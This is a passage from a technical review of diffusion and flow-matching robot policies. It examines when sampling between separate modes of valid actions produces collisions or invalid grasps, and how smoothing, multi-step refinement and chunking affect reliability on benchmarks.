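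Chen also explains why a network might learn this score. For a two-layer network with one input, penalising large weights is essentially the same as penalising the total bending of the function, ∫|f″(x)| dx. Chen proves that, at low noise, the smoothed score bends at most 1 + 8√ε times as much as the least-bending function whose training loss is below ε. For κ = 2, this factor is about 1.9, so training could plausibly produce the smoothed score, but it could also produce a different one.

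In more than one dimension, the smoothing affects only the direction along the line through the training points. Noise perpendicular to that line still shrinks to zero, so samples land on the line. By contrast, stopping the exact sampler early leaves noise in every direction.

Trained networks behaved similarly. With four training points on a line in a plane, a network's samples spread along the line much as the formula predicted. With training points on a circle, samples filled nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. The edges of such a polygon lie inside the circle by up to 7.6% of the radius with eight points and 0.5% with 32, so interpolation can leave the support slightly even within one connected piece. Chen found similar filling on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. The networks for the circle and the curved surfaces had no explicit weight penalty.

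### The same training points, with and without an obstacle

Interpolation is useful within one connected piece of the support and an error between two pieces. A robot that drives straight ahead after demonstrations at −1 and +1 has generalised if the floor between them is clear, but it will collide if there is an obstacle in the middle. In both cases, the training set is a collection of isolated points.

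Bhosale and colleagues divide the samples that are not hallucinations into memorised ones, which lie within a chosen distance of a training example, and generalised ones, which lie farther away. A method that reduces hallucinations must therefore increase memorisation, generalisation or both.

A test that measures only novelty can give leakage a good score. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an image as memorised if its nearest training image is much closer than the second nearest. Smoothing reduced the number of memorised images from 128 in 1,000 samples to as few as 4. In the left-or-right problem, the straight path into the obstacle is equally far from both demonstrations, so it would get the best possible score on this test.

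### How wide can the smoothing be?

Suppose five demonstrators pass the obstacle on the left, at −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 metres, and five more pass on the right at the mirror-image offsets. Neighbours within a cluster are 10 centimetres apart, and the gap between the clusters is 1.6 metres. At low noise, the exact score again points to the nearest demonstration. We then average this score over a window that extends the same distance w to either side of every point.

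If w is 5 centimetres, the window is exactly as wide as the spacing between demonstrations in a cluster. The pulls to the left and right then cancel everywhere between the cluster's first and last demonstrations, so samples stay spread out there. With a narrower window, samples collapse onto the demonstrations as the noise disappears. A wider window extends past the end of the cluster, and the score pushes samples towards the cluster's centre.

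In the middle of the gap, the two clusters pull in opposite directions, and the score pushes samples away from the centre. Each time the noise halves, the distance of a nearby sample from the centre grows by a factor of

2^(0.8/w − 1),

with w in metres. The push disappears when w reaches 80 centimetres, half the width of the gap.

| Half-width w of the window | Where samples in a cluster end | Growth in distance from the gap's centre per halving of the noise |
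| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 cm | On the demonstrations | More than 33,000-fold |
| 5 cm | Across all 40 cm of the cluster | 33,000-fold |
| 10 cm | Across the inner 30 cm | 128-fold |
| 20 cm | Across the inner 10 cm | 8-fold |
| 40 cm | At the cluster's centre | 2-fold |
| 80 cm | At the cluster's centre | None |

Windows about 5 to 20 centimetres wide therefore fill in at least part of each cluster without bridging the gap. At widths that are not multiples of 5 centimetres, a weak pull remains towards either the demonstrations or the points halfway between them. In general, the window must cover the largest spacing within a mode but be narrower than the gap between modes.

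Such a width may not exist if there are too few demonstrations. With four, at −2.4, −0.8, +0.8 and +2.4 metres, the two on each side are 1.6 metres apart, and the gap across the obstacle is also 1.6 metres. A window wide enough to fill in the valid offsets on the left and right also fills in the offsets that hit the obstacle, and these four numbers alone don't identify the interval to avoid.

*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a finite dataset often has many plausible interpolations, and that which one a model produces depends on the network and its training. In the paper's two-dimensional tests, changing the direction of the smoothing changed even the number of connected pieces in the output. When the training points lay on a wavy circle, a little smoothing preserved the waves, more produced a plain circle, and still more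 collapsed everything to the centre. This ambiguity is likely to be worse for action chunks, because neighbouring examples tend to be far apart in high dimensions.

They also explain why moderate smoothing of the score does less damage than blurring the data. If the smoothing window has roughly the same shape everywhere, smoothing the score amounts to averaging the log density over that window. The log density is hugely negative where there are no data, so the smoothed density stays very low wherever the window extends even partly into such a region. With 100 compressed images of the digit 4, smoothing the score produced new images that looked like 4s, whereas adding comparable noise to the images quickly spoiled them.

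Their main theorem limits the smoothing relative to the reach of the data's support, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the support. Two pieces 1.6 metres apart have a reach of at most 80 centimetres, because a point halfway between them has two nearest points. This is the same limit as in the two-cluster example. However, the theorem covers only much gentler smoothing, which changes a point's distance from the support by less than 1/96 of the reach, or about 8 millimetres here.

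### When do errors keep samples on the support?

Smoothing is only one kind of error. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) studied which samplers still produce valid samples when the score or velocity is slightly wrong. They found that this depends on the directions in which small errors grow most.

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the finished sample with respect to the latent. The sampler stretches small disturbances most along the eigenvectors of JJᵀ with the largest eigenvalues, called the leading Lyapunov vectors. If the support has d dimensions, the first d of these vectors span the most sensitive subspace. A model is aligned if this subspace is perpendicular to the score of the true distribution at every point on the boundary of the support. That score points straight towards the support, so errors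 in an aligned model mainly move samples along the support instead of away from it.

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq prove that a sampler is aligned if its velocity pulls samples towards the support late in sampling, motion along the support barely interacts with motion across it, and certain other conditions hold. A sampler can also be aligned without meeting all these conditions. In a model of handwritten digits, moving an image along its most sensitive direction gave another recognisable digit, while moving it along the hundredth most sensitive direction produced artefacts.

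Another experiment used data on two separate crescents in a plane. Large errors added to the exact score of a diffusion model shifted the samples along the crescents but did not visibly move them off. Flow-matching models were less robust to errors in their velocity, and the most robust of them was also the best aligned. A deterministic diffusion sampler was just as robust as one that adds fresh noise during sampling, so the noise does not explain the difference.

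Alignment protects more against drifting off a mode than against leakage between modes. Its definition concerns points on the support, but a latent in the seam produces a sample in the gap. In the gap, the most sensitive direction typically points from one mode to the other, and errors in that direction do the most harm. The crescent experiment was also a mild test of leakage. If the added error changes slowly from place to place, the score keeps its steep slope between the crescents, whereas smoothing flattens that slope.

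Chandramoorthy and de Clercq also derived a formula for the effect of very small errors. In this formula, the change in density at any point is proportional to the density already there, so an empty region stays empty to a first approximation. But a continuous sampler that reaches both modes already puts some probability in the gap, and under the formula an error can increase it.

### Filling a gap on purpose

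Interpolating between demonstrated positions can be useful for a robot, provided that the policy does not average the demonstrated routes. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. Small errors can take it to a position between the two demonstrated paths, where it has no examples to follow. It may then switch repeatedly between left and right until it hits the obstacle.

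The method adds Gaussian noise to the recorded observations and trains a diffusion policy to predict the demonstrator's next actions from the noisy version. At run time, it adds noise of the same size to the robot's current observation before each prediction. A robot between the two paths then sometimes gets a plan for the left path and sometimes one for the right, in proportions that change gradually with its position. Because the policy interpolates the probabilities of the two routes, each plan can still follow a single route.

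Gradual switching is not safe on its own. If a robot slightly to the right of the left-hand path copies the raw actions recorded there, it may follow a parallel path into the obstacle. The policy therefore generates a sequence of small feedback controllers, each of the form

u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x is the robot's actual state, x̄ and ū are the demonstrated state and action, and K determines how the robot corrects the difference. These controllers steer the robot back to the demonstrated path.

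The guarantee requires controllers that make nearby trajectories converge, and it holds only while the robot is close enough to a demonstrated path for those controllers to work. Block and colleagues show how to compute suitable controllers if the robot's dynamics are known, smooth and possible to stabilise. The chunks must also be long enough for the controllers to take effect, and the noise must be small compared with the error the task can tolerate.

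In a simulated quadrotor task, a policy that generated controllers did better with one demonstration than a policy that generated raw actions did with ten. On three simulated manipulation tasks, adding noise both in training and at run time clearly outperformed adding it only in training, once the noise was large enough to matter.

The method does not prevent the generator from producing samples between modes. The guarantee assumes that the diffusion model accurately reproduces the distribution of demonstrated controllers, and a controller sequence halfway between left and right counts as an error. The bound sums the errors of all chunks in a run, so a model that puts 1% of its samples in the gap adds at least 0.2 to the bound on the failure probability over 20 chunks.

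## How does a sample from the gap become an invalid robot action?

Many of the large robot models released in 2026 compute their movements from Gaussian noise with a continuous network, so the results on leakage apply to them whenever the set of valid actions is disconnected.

### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and the robot's joint positions, and computes motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters encodes the images and the text. An action head with 860 million parameters, trained by flow matching, then turns Gaussian noise into a chunk of 50 actions in five steps. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them before starting a new chunk. Most of the tested robots ran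 at 50 actions per second, so they started a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

*ScaleVLA* (2026) scales this design up to 552 billion parameters. The vision-language part runs once per chunk, and the action head reuses its output in all four sampling steps. For a given observation, only the noise differs between samples, as in the leakage theorems. GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026), a model for humanoid robots, pairs a vision-language model with a 32-layer diffusion network. *DM0* (2026) and *VLAFlow* (2026) use flow matching.

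World-action models also predict what the cameras will see next. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T 2 generates the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce what the video shows. Predicting video does not by itself change how a model generates actions from noise. The world-action model in *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026), for example, still uses flow matching to turn Gaussian noise into an action chunk.

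*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is an exception because its flow starts from the robot's recent actions. Without added noise, such a policy would return only one action chunk for each history. If demonstrators with the same history went both left and right, that chunk could be the average of the two routes.

Four or five integration steps can be enough to separate the modes of a long action chunk, because those modes are farther apart than the modes of a single-number action. When the action was a single number, five steps with the exact velocity still sent 1.3% of samples into the obstacle. Now suppose two routes differ by 2 units at each of 50 time steps, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise. As chunks they are about 14 units apart, and the same calculation sends only about one sample in two million into the obstacle. Most of the samples that such an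 action head sends into the obstacle would therefore have to come from errors in the learned velocity.

The finished chunk goes to a low-level controller. Ai and colleagues' robots use a PD controller, which pushes each joint towards its commanded position, and pushes harder the farther the joint is from that position. The controller has no information about obstacles, so if the commanded route leads through a table, the arm pushes against the table.

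### Action and plan hallucinations

Soh and Lim define an invalid action with a function f(s, a), which is 1 if executing action a from state s respects all physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. These constraints include joint limits, torque limits and collision avoidance. They call a generated action with f(s, a) = 0 an action hallucination. For an action chunk, the test covers every state the robot passes through, so a route that passes through a table fails even if it ends in free space.

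A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or does not end at the goal. The "plan" is everything the robot does from start to finish, not a written list of subtasks. A robot that stops in front of the obstacle and waits until its time runs out has produced a plan hallucination without any action hallucinations.

These definitions classify actions by outcome, regardless of cause. A robot that drives into a glass door because its cameras missed it has also produced an action hallucination. Soh and Lim's theorems don't cover such perception errors, but nobody can rule them out on a real robot, so a collision alone is not evidence of a bridge sample.

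### Where valid actions fall into separate pieces

Soh and Lim mention different grasp directions and the multiple solutions of inverse kinematics, as well as the two sides of an obstacle. For example, a robot arm that moves in a horizontal plane and has two 50-centimetre links may have to press a button on a wall 80 centimetres from its shoulder. It can reach the button by bending its elbow 74 degrees to the left or right and turning its shoulder 37 degrees the other way. The average of these two solutions is a straight arm, which would put the hand 20 centimetres inside the wall. Any continuous change from one solution to the other must pass through a straight or completely folded elbow, and neither puts the hand on the button.

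This gap depends on how the policy represents its actions. Ai and colleagues' model can output either joint positions or hand positions. If it outputs hand positions, a separate solver computes the joint angles. Both elbow positions then correspond to the same output, so the action head no longer has to select one.

Whether the valid grasp directions are connected depends on the object's surroundings. A gripper can approach an unobstructed round cup from any side, so the valid directions form a connected circle. If a wall blocks the back and other dishes block the front, only two separate groups of directions remain, on the left and right.

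Demonstrators also differ in speed and skill. Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on such varied data would average different modes together. They label each demonstration with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, and include these labels in the model's prompt. Without the labels, performance fell on all the tasks they tested. This may be partly because the model could no longer distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones. The labels can separate fast runs from slow ones, but not a route on the left from an equally fast and careful one on the right.

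### Single steps and whole chunks

Far from the obstacle, every small action is safe, so the safe actions have no gap between them. A gap appears once a chunk of actions is long enough to reach the obstacle, and that length depends on the robot's speed. At half a metre per second and 50 actions per second, a chunk of 50 actions covers only half a metre. If the obstacle is two metres ahead and the robot keeps moving forward, a chunk of more than 200 actions reaches it. By then the robot must be at least half a metre to the left or right of the centre, so the safe chunks form two disconnected sets.

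This argument requires the robot to keep moving. If it may slow down and stop, we can gradually change a left-hand route into a right-hand one without any collision. We shorten the left-hand route until the robot stays where it is, and then lengthen the right-hand route from there. Every chunk along the way is safe, so the safe chunks form one connected set and the theorem does not imply any collisions.

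The theorem applies again if we count an action as valid only when it is safe and the robot can still reach its goal in time. Standing still for too long is then invalid, so the left-hand and right-hand routes are separate again. A policy that covers both routes must sometimes produce an invalid action, but that action can stall the robot instead of causing a collision. A vehicle that cannot stop in time does not have this safe alternative.

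Even where the two routes can be connected through a standstill, a trained network may connect them through the obstacle instead. If no demonstrator ever stopped, nothing in the data would lead the network to use the standstill.

Many systems predict a long chunk but execute only the beginning of it. Soh and Lim explain that the long prediction keeps the motion coherent, while early replanning delays an irreversible commitment to one mode. Suppose the obstacle is 40 centimetres ahead and the policy generates a 50-centimetre chunk that goes straight. If the robot executes only half the chunk, it replans 15 centimetres before the obstacle. The next chunk, generated from new noise, may take it round one side if it can turn sharply enough.

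Frequent replanning can also create invalid actions. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping chunks to reduce jitter. If one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average can lead into the obstacle, even though both chunks were valid. Ai and colleagues instead give the action head the part of the previous chunk that is still under way. This smooths the motion and should make a sudden change of sides less likely, but if the previous chunk was bad, the next may continue it.

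### Leakage between parallel strips

Soh and Lim tested their theory on actions that are points in a plane. The safe actions lay in M horizontal strips, with forbidden gaps of width 2W between them. The training data were spread evenly over the strips. They trained a flow-matching model and a diffusion model on these data, each with the same small network and for 100,000 steps. Both samplers were deterministic, so each two-dimensional latent gave exactly one action.

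For every combination of settings, they drew a million samples and counted those outside all the strips. That is enough to reveal rare leakage, since a rate of one in 10,000 would give about 100 invalid actions, with a standard error of 10.

Soh and Lim found that leakage rose roughly linearly with the number of strips and also grew with W/L, where L is the generator's estimated steepness. For a diffusion model trained on two modes, they plotted the latents that led to forbidden actions and found them along the boundary between the two groups of valid latents.

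This test also counts a point just past the edge of a strip as invalid, so some invalid samples may not be bridges between modes. But if the model blurred every edge by the same amount, the same share of each strip's samples would fall outside it, however many strips there were. Fixed-width blur therefore can't explain why leakage rose with M.

The trend with W/L is weaker evidence, because a model can produce far more samples in the gap than the theorem's minimum. Training also sets the network's steepness, so W/L partly depends on how well the network learned the data.

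### Failure without a gap

Even when the valid actions form a connected set, they can be hard to hit if the set is very thin. In another simulation by Soh and Lim, a gripper must grasp a mug from the side. Each action has seven numbers: two for the gripper's horizontal position, one each for its height, roll and pitch, and the sine and cosine of its yaw, the compass direction in which it points. The gripper may approach from any angle and at any height within a certain range, and these two choices determine all seven numbers. The ideal grasps therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, connected like the side of a tin.

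A real gripper tolerates small errors. Let δ be the largest distance from the surface at which a grasp still works. The probability S of a valid grasp then satisfies

S ≤ C δ^(d−k) p_max,

where d is the number of dimensions of the action, here 7, and k is the number of dimensions of the surface, here 2. The constant C depends on the surface, and p_max is the highest density that the policy reaches within the tolerance. Halving the tolerance divides δ⁵ by 32, so the density must be 32 times as high for the bound to allow the same success rate.

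Part of this factor comes from encoding yaw, a single angle, as a sine and cosine that are not independent. If the policy produced the angle directly, the space would have six dimensions and the factor would be 16.

The effect is severe even for a policy with small errors. Suppose the errors in the five directions away from the surface are independent Gaussians with the same standard deviation. If the tolerance is three standard deviations, 89% of grasps succeed. At half that tolerance, 19% succeed, and at a quarter of it, 1% do. In the simulation, the failure rates of both the flow-matching and diffusion models also rose sharply as the tolerance tightened.

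These misses lie close to a valid action, unlike most bridge samples. Soh and Lim's hallucination rate counts both kinds of error, so it can't be used to tell which problem a policy has. The distance from each failed action to the nearest valid one would be more informative.

Tight tolerances can also create gaps. In the two-link arm example, the straight arm misses the button by 20 centimetres. A tolerance of 20 centimetres would allow a continuous path of valid actions between the two elbow positions, but a tolerance of 1 centimetre separates them.

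### Collapse, fold or miss

A policy can concentrate its actions near a thin surface in two ways. It can squeeze a large region of latents into a small region of actions, which Soh and Lim call collapse, or map several regions of latents onto the same actions, which they call folding. For example, |z| folds the number line because z and −z give the same output, and this doubles the density of the positive numbers. A policy that does neither must miss the surface more often as the tolerance shrinks.

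For a failure rate of at most η, their theorem requires

N × m^(−d) ≥ (1 − η) δ^(−(d−k)) / (C ρ_max),

where ρ_max is the highest density of the latents. N is the largest number of latents that give the same valid action, and m is the smallest factor by which the generator scales short distances near the valid set. A large N means folding, and a small m means collapse.

An exact flow is invertible and cannot fold, so N is 1 and the policy has to squeeze. In the mug example, each halving of the tolerance requires m to shrink by a factor of at least 2^(5/7), or about 1.6. A generator that squeezes only the five directions away from the surface and leaves the other two unchanged needs a slightly larger factor of 2.

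Repeated refinement helps because the squeezing multiplies over the steps. If each step can at most halve distances, tightening the tolerance tenfold takes only about 2.4 more steps according to the theorem, or 3.3 if the generator squeezes only the five directions. Soh and Lim measured the strongest squeeze in each step of their trained samplers and found that it became weaker when they used more steps.

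Taking enough steps is necessary for high precision but does not guarantee it. With five equal steps, an error of 0.05 in the velocity at the last step moves the finished action by 0.01. If one unit corresponds to 50 centimetres, that is 5 millimetres, which may be too much for inserting a plug.

A policy may face both a gap between modes and a thin set of valid actions. Its sampler must then stretch distances along the line between the modes and squeeze them in the directions away from each mode. A single step that does both must scale distances by extremely different amounts in different directions, whereas a sampler with many steps can stretch and squeeze a little in each.

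### Small error rates over long tasks

A robot makes many decisions in a task, and one bad action can be enough to ruin it. For a task with T decisions, Soh and Lim show that

P(success) ≤ γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_T.

Here γₜ is the policy's highest probability of making progress with t decisions left, across all states from which it can still reach the goal. If each action in a 50-step run has a 2% chance of being invalid, the chance of a run with no invalid actions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, it is about 95%.

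Leakage between modes usually occurs only at some steps. A robot driving through a room, for example, has to choose a side only when it comes to an obstacle. If it comes to four obstacles and has a 2% chance of hitting each one, it completes about 92% of its runs. Precision can be a problem at many more steps, such as when the robot has to keep a tool in contact with a surface.

Current robots can be quite reliable on repetitive work. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports a 96% success rate for humanoid robots that handled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories. If such a task consisted of 50 equally difficult decisions and any error made the task fail, a 96% success rate would mean that the robots got only about 0.08% of the decisions wrong.

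Longer chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder. If the robot executes 25 actions at a time, a task of 50 actions needs two decisions. If 2% of single actions are invalid, a robot that chooses one action at a time has a 60% chance of getting through 25 steps without an invalid action, so 25-action chunks do better as long as fewer than 40% of them are invalid. But with a longer chunk, the robot may have to commit to one side of an obstacle, stay within a tight tolerance for many steps in a row and move without new camera images. Soh and Lim therefore expect an intermediate length to work best.

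## How often does this cause failures in robot policies?

Samples between modes probably cause few failures on the most common robot policy benchmarks. Most observations in those benchmarks have only one distinct valid continuation, so there are no separate modes for a sample to fall between. Such failures are much more common in tasks designed to have many valid routes. Researchers do not yet know whether everyday robot work is more like these tasks or the common benchmarks.

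### Four navigation tasks with known routes

Datres and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a point moves through a unit square. The Circle task has two valid routes around obstacles. Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row, which makes four routes. Radial has 16 goals around a common start, with obstacles between neighbouring directions. Corridor has 16 corridors from one start to one endpoint.

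Each policy was trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task. It generated the complete route of 60 positions from one picture of the starting scene and could not replan. A run succeeded if the route avoided the obstacles, ended within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and was at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

Deterministic regression averaged the routes and scored zero on all four tasks. The table shows the results for the flow-matching policy. Sensitivity is the measured steepness of the generator map, divided by the smallest distance between two modes.

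| Task | Valid routes | Success rate | Sensitivity | Interpolated latents that gave invalid routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 2 | 1.00 | 7.9 | None |
| Sequential | 4 | 0.99 | 17.7 | About 0.1% |
| Radial | 16 | 0.47 | 2.63 | About half |
| Corridor | 16 | 0.41 | 1.67 | About half |

Averages over three training runs were similar, at 94%, 91%, 49% and 44%. The pattern fits the theory that a policy which covers many modes must either be steep or leak, but the two measurements in the last columns are not independent. Datres and colleagues obtained both by choosing 100 pairs of latents that gave valid routes in different modes and moving from one latent in each pair to the other in 100 small steps. They recorded the last latent that gave the first route and the first latent that gave the second. The sensitivity is the distance between those two routes divided by the distance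 between those two latents, so a wide band of invalid latents between the modes makes it low almost by definition.

The figure of 7.9 for Circle is a lower limit. Two random latents in 120 dimensions are about 15.5 apart, so each step of the grid between them covers about 0.155. Datres and colleagues recorded the same distance between the two latents, so the seam was too thin for their grid to resolve, and the policy may be far steeper than 7.9.

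The share of invalid interpolated latents also does not measure the leakage rate, because the policy rarely draws latents so close to the centre of the noise. A point halfway between two random latents is about 7.7 from the centre, whereas almost all latents the policy draws are about 11 from it. The success rates are a better guide to how often the policy fails, but they do not distinguish failures caused by bridge samples from other failures.

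Some of the failures may come from poor precision. The closest two routes in Corridor are only about 0.024 apart on average, compared with 0.56 in Circle, so even a small error can put a route into an obstacle. Datres and colleagues also tested several policies with an encoder that computes a latent from a demonstrated route. Across the four tasks, 28 to 35% of these latents decoded to invalid routes. Each of these latents should belong to a particular mode, so many of the errors probably weren't caused by a seam.

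A policy with discrete latents builds each latent from a list of learned codes, so the topological argument does not apply to it. It still succeeded in only 52% of runs on each of the two 16-route tasks, although no other policy did better. Bad combinations of codes may explain some of the failures. The codes could form 256 combinations for 16 routes, and at run time the policy drew from all of them with equal probability, including any that training had not used.

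### Few choices in the standard benchmarks

Datres and colleagues then estimated how many modes common robot datasets contain. For each of 1,000 robot states per dataset, they found similar states in other demonstrations and compared what the demonstrators did next. They fitted a smooth density to these continuations and counted its peaks, ignoring any that held less than 2.5% of the probability. For the navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, they estimated 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

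The next table lists the estimates for continuations of 10 and 30 actions, and the scores of regression and flow matching at the end of training. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the score measures how well the block overlaps it.

| Dataset | Modes per state, 10 / 30 actions | Regression | Flow matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 1.07 / 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 / 1.03 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
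| Meta-World | 1.04 / 1.07 | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 / 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 goals | 0.47 of 2 goals |
| Kitchen | 1.14 / 1.23 | 2.76 of 4 goals | 2.53 of 4 goals |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 / 2.27 | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

Flow matching did better on Push-T and on a version of Kitchen that uses camera images. Regression did as well or better on the other simulated tasks. Flow matching scored very low on BlockPush because its performance collapsed late in training. An earlier version of the same policy reached 1.61 goals. Regression was nearly six times as fast on average.

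A task can include an important choice even when the average is close to one. If a robot has two options during 5% of a run and one option the rest of the time, the average is 1.05, but a bad action during that 5% can still ruin the run. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated in starting or branching states. Their tissue-grasping data averaged only 1.47 for 10-action continuations, even though they deliberately split the data between two strategies.

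The estimates also depend on how similar two states must be to count as neighbours. With the strictest setting, the estimate for Kitchen was exactly 1, possibly only because the method found too few neighbouring demonstrations to reveal a second option.

### Two ways to grasp tissue

The tissue-grasping test is the best evidence that averaging between modes can ruin a task on a physical robot. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model of a human abdomen, on either side of a sensitive area, such as a tumour, but not in the area itself. Datres and colleagues recorded 45 demonstrations of each grasp and tested every policy 20 times. The regression policy grasped the forbidden area in all 20 runs, even though it computed a new chunk after every two actions.

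The flow-matching policy used both sides equally often and grasped the forbidden area once in 20 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of such grasps is about 0.1% to 25%. That one bad grasp could have been a bridge sample, but the experiment does not establish this. A policy that had collapsed to one side grasped the forbidden area twice, though it still succeeded in 85% of runs. Its errors are hard to explain as interpolation between modes, because it used only one side.

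This test never blocked the one approach that the collapsed policy had kept. *From Noise to Control* (2026) does test that kind of change. It uses demonstrations of a robot opening a drawer in several distinct ways, then adds constraints that make some of them impossible.

### Much ado about noising

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) challenges the common belief that generative policies do well because they represent several modes. Pan and colleagues compared regression and flow matching on 28 benchmarks, covering policies that receive robot states, camera images, 3D point clouds or language instructions. Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policies better networks, but Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both. They turned a flow policy into a regression policy by setting its noise and time inputs to zero.

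With this control, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well on most benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, which required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between regression and flow matching.

Pan and colleagues ran three further tests for modes in the policies themselves. They first chose situations that seemed especially ambiguous, including the moment in Push-T when the robot faces the block on its axis of symmetry. They drew many action chunks from the flow policy in each situation and found a single cluster every time. In Push-T, all the sampled paths went round the same side, although Chi and colleagues had used this task as an example of a robot with two valid routes.

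They then replaced each random action with the average of 64 actions generated from the same observation. Success fell from 97 to 95% on Push-T, from 99 to 97% on Kitchen and from 80 to 76% on Tool-Hang, one of the high-precision tasks. The average should have failed often if the 64 actions had belonged to different modes. This suggests that the policies generated one cluster of actions per observation. Such a policy has no gap between clusters for a sample to land in, so bridge samples of this kind cannot explain many of its failures.

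In the last test, they removed the variation from the demonstrations by using recordings of a trained flow policy acting on Tool-Hang with its latent fixed at zero. They then trained new policies on these recordings. Flow matching still beat regression, 72% to 64%. With the original human demonstrations, flow matching had scored 78% and regression 58%.

Pan and colleagues conclude that hidden modes cannot explain the whole advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variation in the human data may account for more than half of the original gap. That variation may include separate modes, but it could also be uneven timing or ordinary noise, both of which a deterministic policy would remove.

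### Does a flow policy react more sharply?

Another possible advantage of flow matching is that its many steps might let the policy change its action more abruptly when the observation changes. This is separate from the steepness L of the generator map, which measures how sharply the action changes with the latent.

Pan and colleagues prove that the advantage is limited if the actions for each observation form a single, suitably concentrated mode. If the velocity changes by at most L_o per unit change in the observation, the finished action changes by at most

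L_o × √(1 + 1/κ),

where κ is larger when the actions are more tightly concentrated. More sampling steps do not raise this limit. In measurements on Push-T, Kitchen and Tool-Hang, the regression policies were actually more sensitive than the flow policies. On Push-T, for instance, the averages were 0.90 and 0.45.

A deterministic policy can therefore behave in varied ways without sampling from several modes. In Kitchen, regression completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow matching did. On BlockPush, Datres and colleagues found that regression produced as much variety as an almost even split between two sequences would. Small differences in the starting position were enough to determine which sequence the robot followed.

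A policy that switches routes in this way can still fail at observations in between, as in the example of the purple obstacle. The tests with repeated samples would miss these failures because they hold the observation fixed. Finding them would require testing many closely spaced observations around the point where the policy switches routes.

### Two steps instead of many

Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow matching on precise tasks to a combination of two features. The network refines its answer in several passes, each with its own training target, and it sees noisy inputs during training. To test this explanation, they built a policy with only two passes. For observation o, it computes

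â₀ = π(o, 0), then â = π(o, 0.9 â₀).

The first pass receives no information about the action. During training, the second pass receives 0.9a + 0.1z, where a is the demonstrated action and z is Gaussian noise. At run time, it receives a scaled copy of the first pass's output with no noise added, so the policy always returns the same action for the same observation.

This policy performed about as well as flow matching with nine steps. Pan and colleagues also used both methods to fine-tune π₀, an earlier robot model from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO. On the suite of long tasks, the two-pass policy scored 82.2%, flow matching 81.6% and regression with squared error 78.0%. Adding only noise gave about the same results as regression, and adding only a second pass gave worse results.

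The policies made similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so these errors did not explain the difference. Pan and colleagues therefore moved the robot slightly away from the demonstrated path and measured how far each policy's action fell outside the range of expert actions nearby. Flow matching and the two-pass policy stayed closer to that range. This fits Soh and Lim's argument that repeated refinement helps a policy produce actions within a thin valid set, but Pan and colleagues say the reason for the effect is unknown.

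Refinement can also move an averaged action to one of the demonstrated ones. Suppose 60% of demonstrators pass the obstacle at +1 and 40% at −1. The ideal first pass returns the average, 0.2, which would steer the robot into the obstacle. The second pass then receives 0.18. In its training data, inputs cluster tightly around +0.9 and −0.9, so an input of 0.18 is far more likely to have come from +1 than from −1. The ideal output is therefore almost exactly +1, and the robot passes safely on the right every time.

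With an exact 50–50 split, both passes return zero and the robot hits the obstacle. A real network is also less reliable here than the ideal one, because 0.18 is more than seven standard deviations from the nearest cluster of training inputs. The results of Pan and colleagues therefore show that a robot often doesn't need a faithful copy of the demonstrators' distribution, but not that averages between modes are safe. In their toy example with two valid actions, regression produced an action in the middle, while the generative policy learned both.

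### When predictions from different moments disagree

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) also found that their diffusion policies tended to produce one mode per observation. They trained the policies on LIBERO, four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and three tasks with a physical robot arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. The physical tasks had only 50 demonstrations each, so they are a small sample of what robots do.

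Their results suggest that a policy can still make conflicting predictions at different moments. One version of their policy predicted the current action from each of several recent observations and averaged the predictions. Another picked one of the observations at random and used only the prediction from it. The two versions' success rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points on eight of the nine benchmark entries. On the ninth, Tool-Hang, averaging succeeded in 42% of runs and random choice in 72%.

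In Pan and colleagues' experiment on the same task, averaging many actions from one observation lowered performance by only four points. The harm in Lazzati and colleagues' experiment must therefore come mainly from averaging actions from different observations. One possible reason is that these actions conflict in timing. Pan and colleagues note that human demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time before the insertion, so one prediction may be to wait while another is to move. Averaging could also make a movement that has to be exact less precise.

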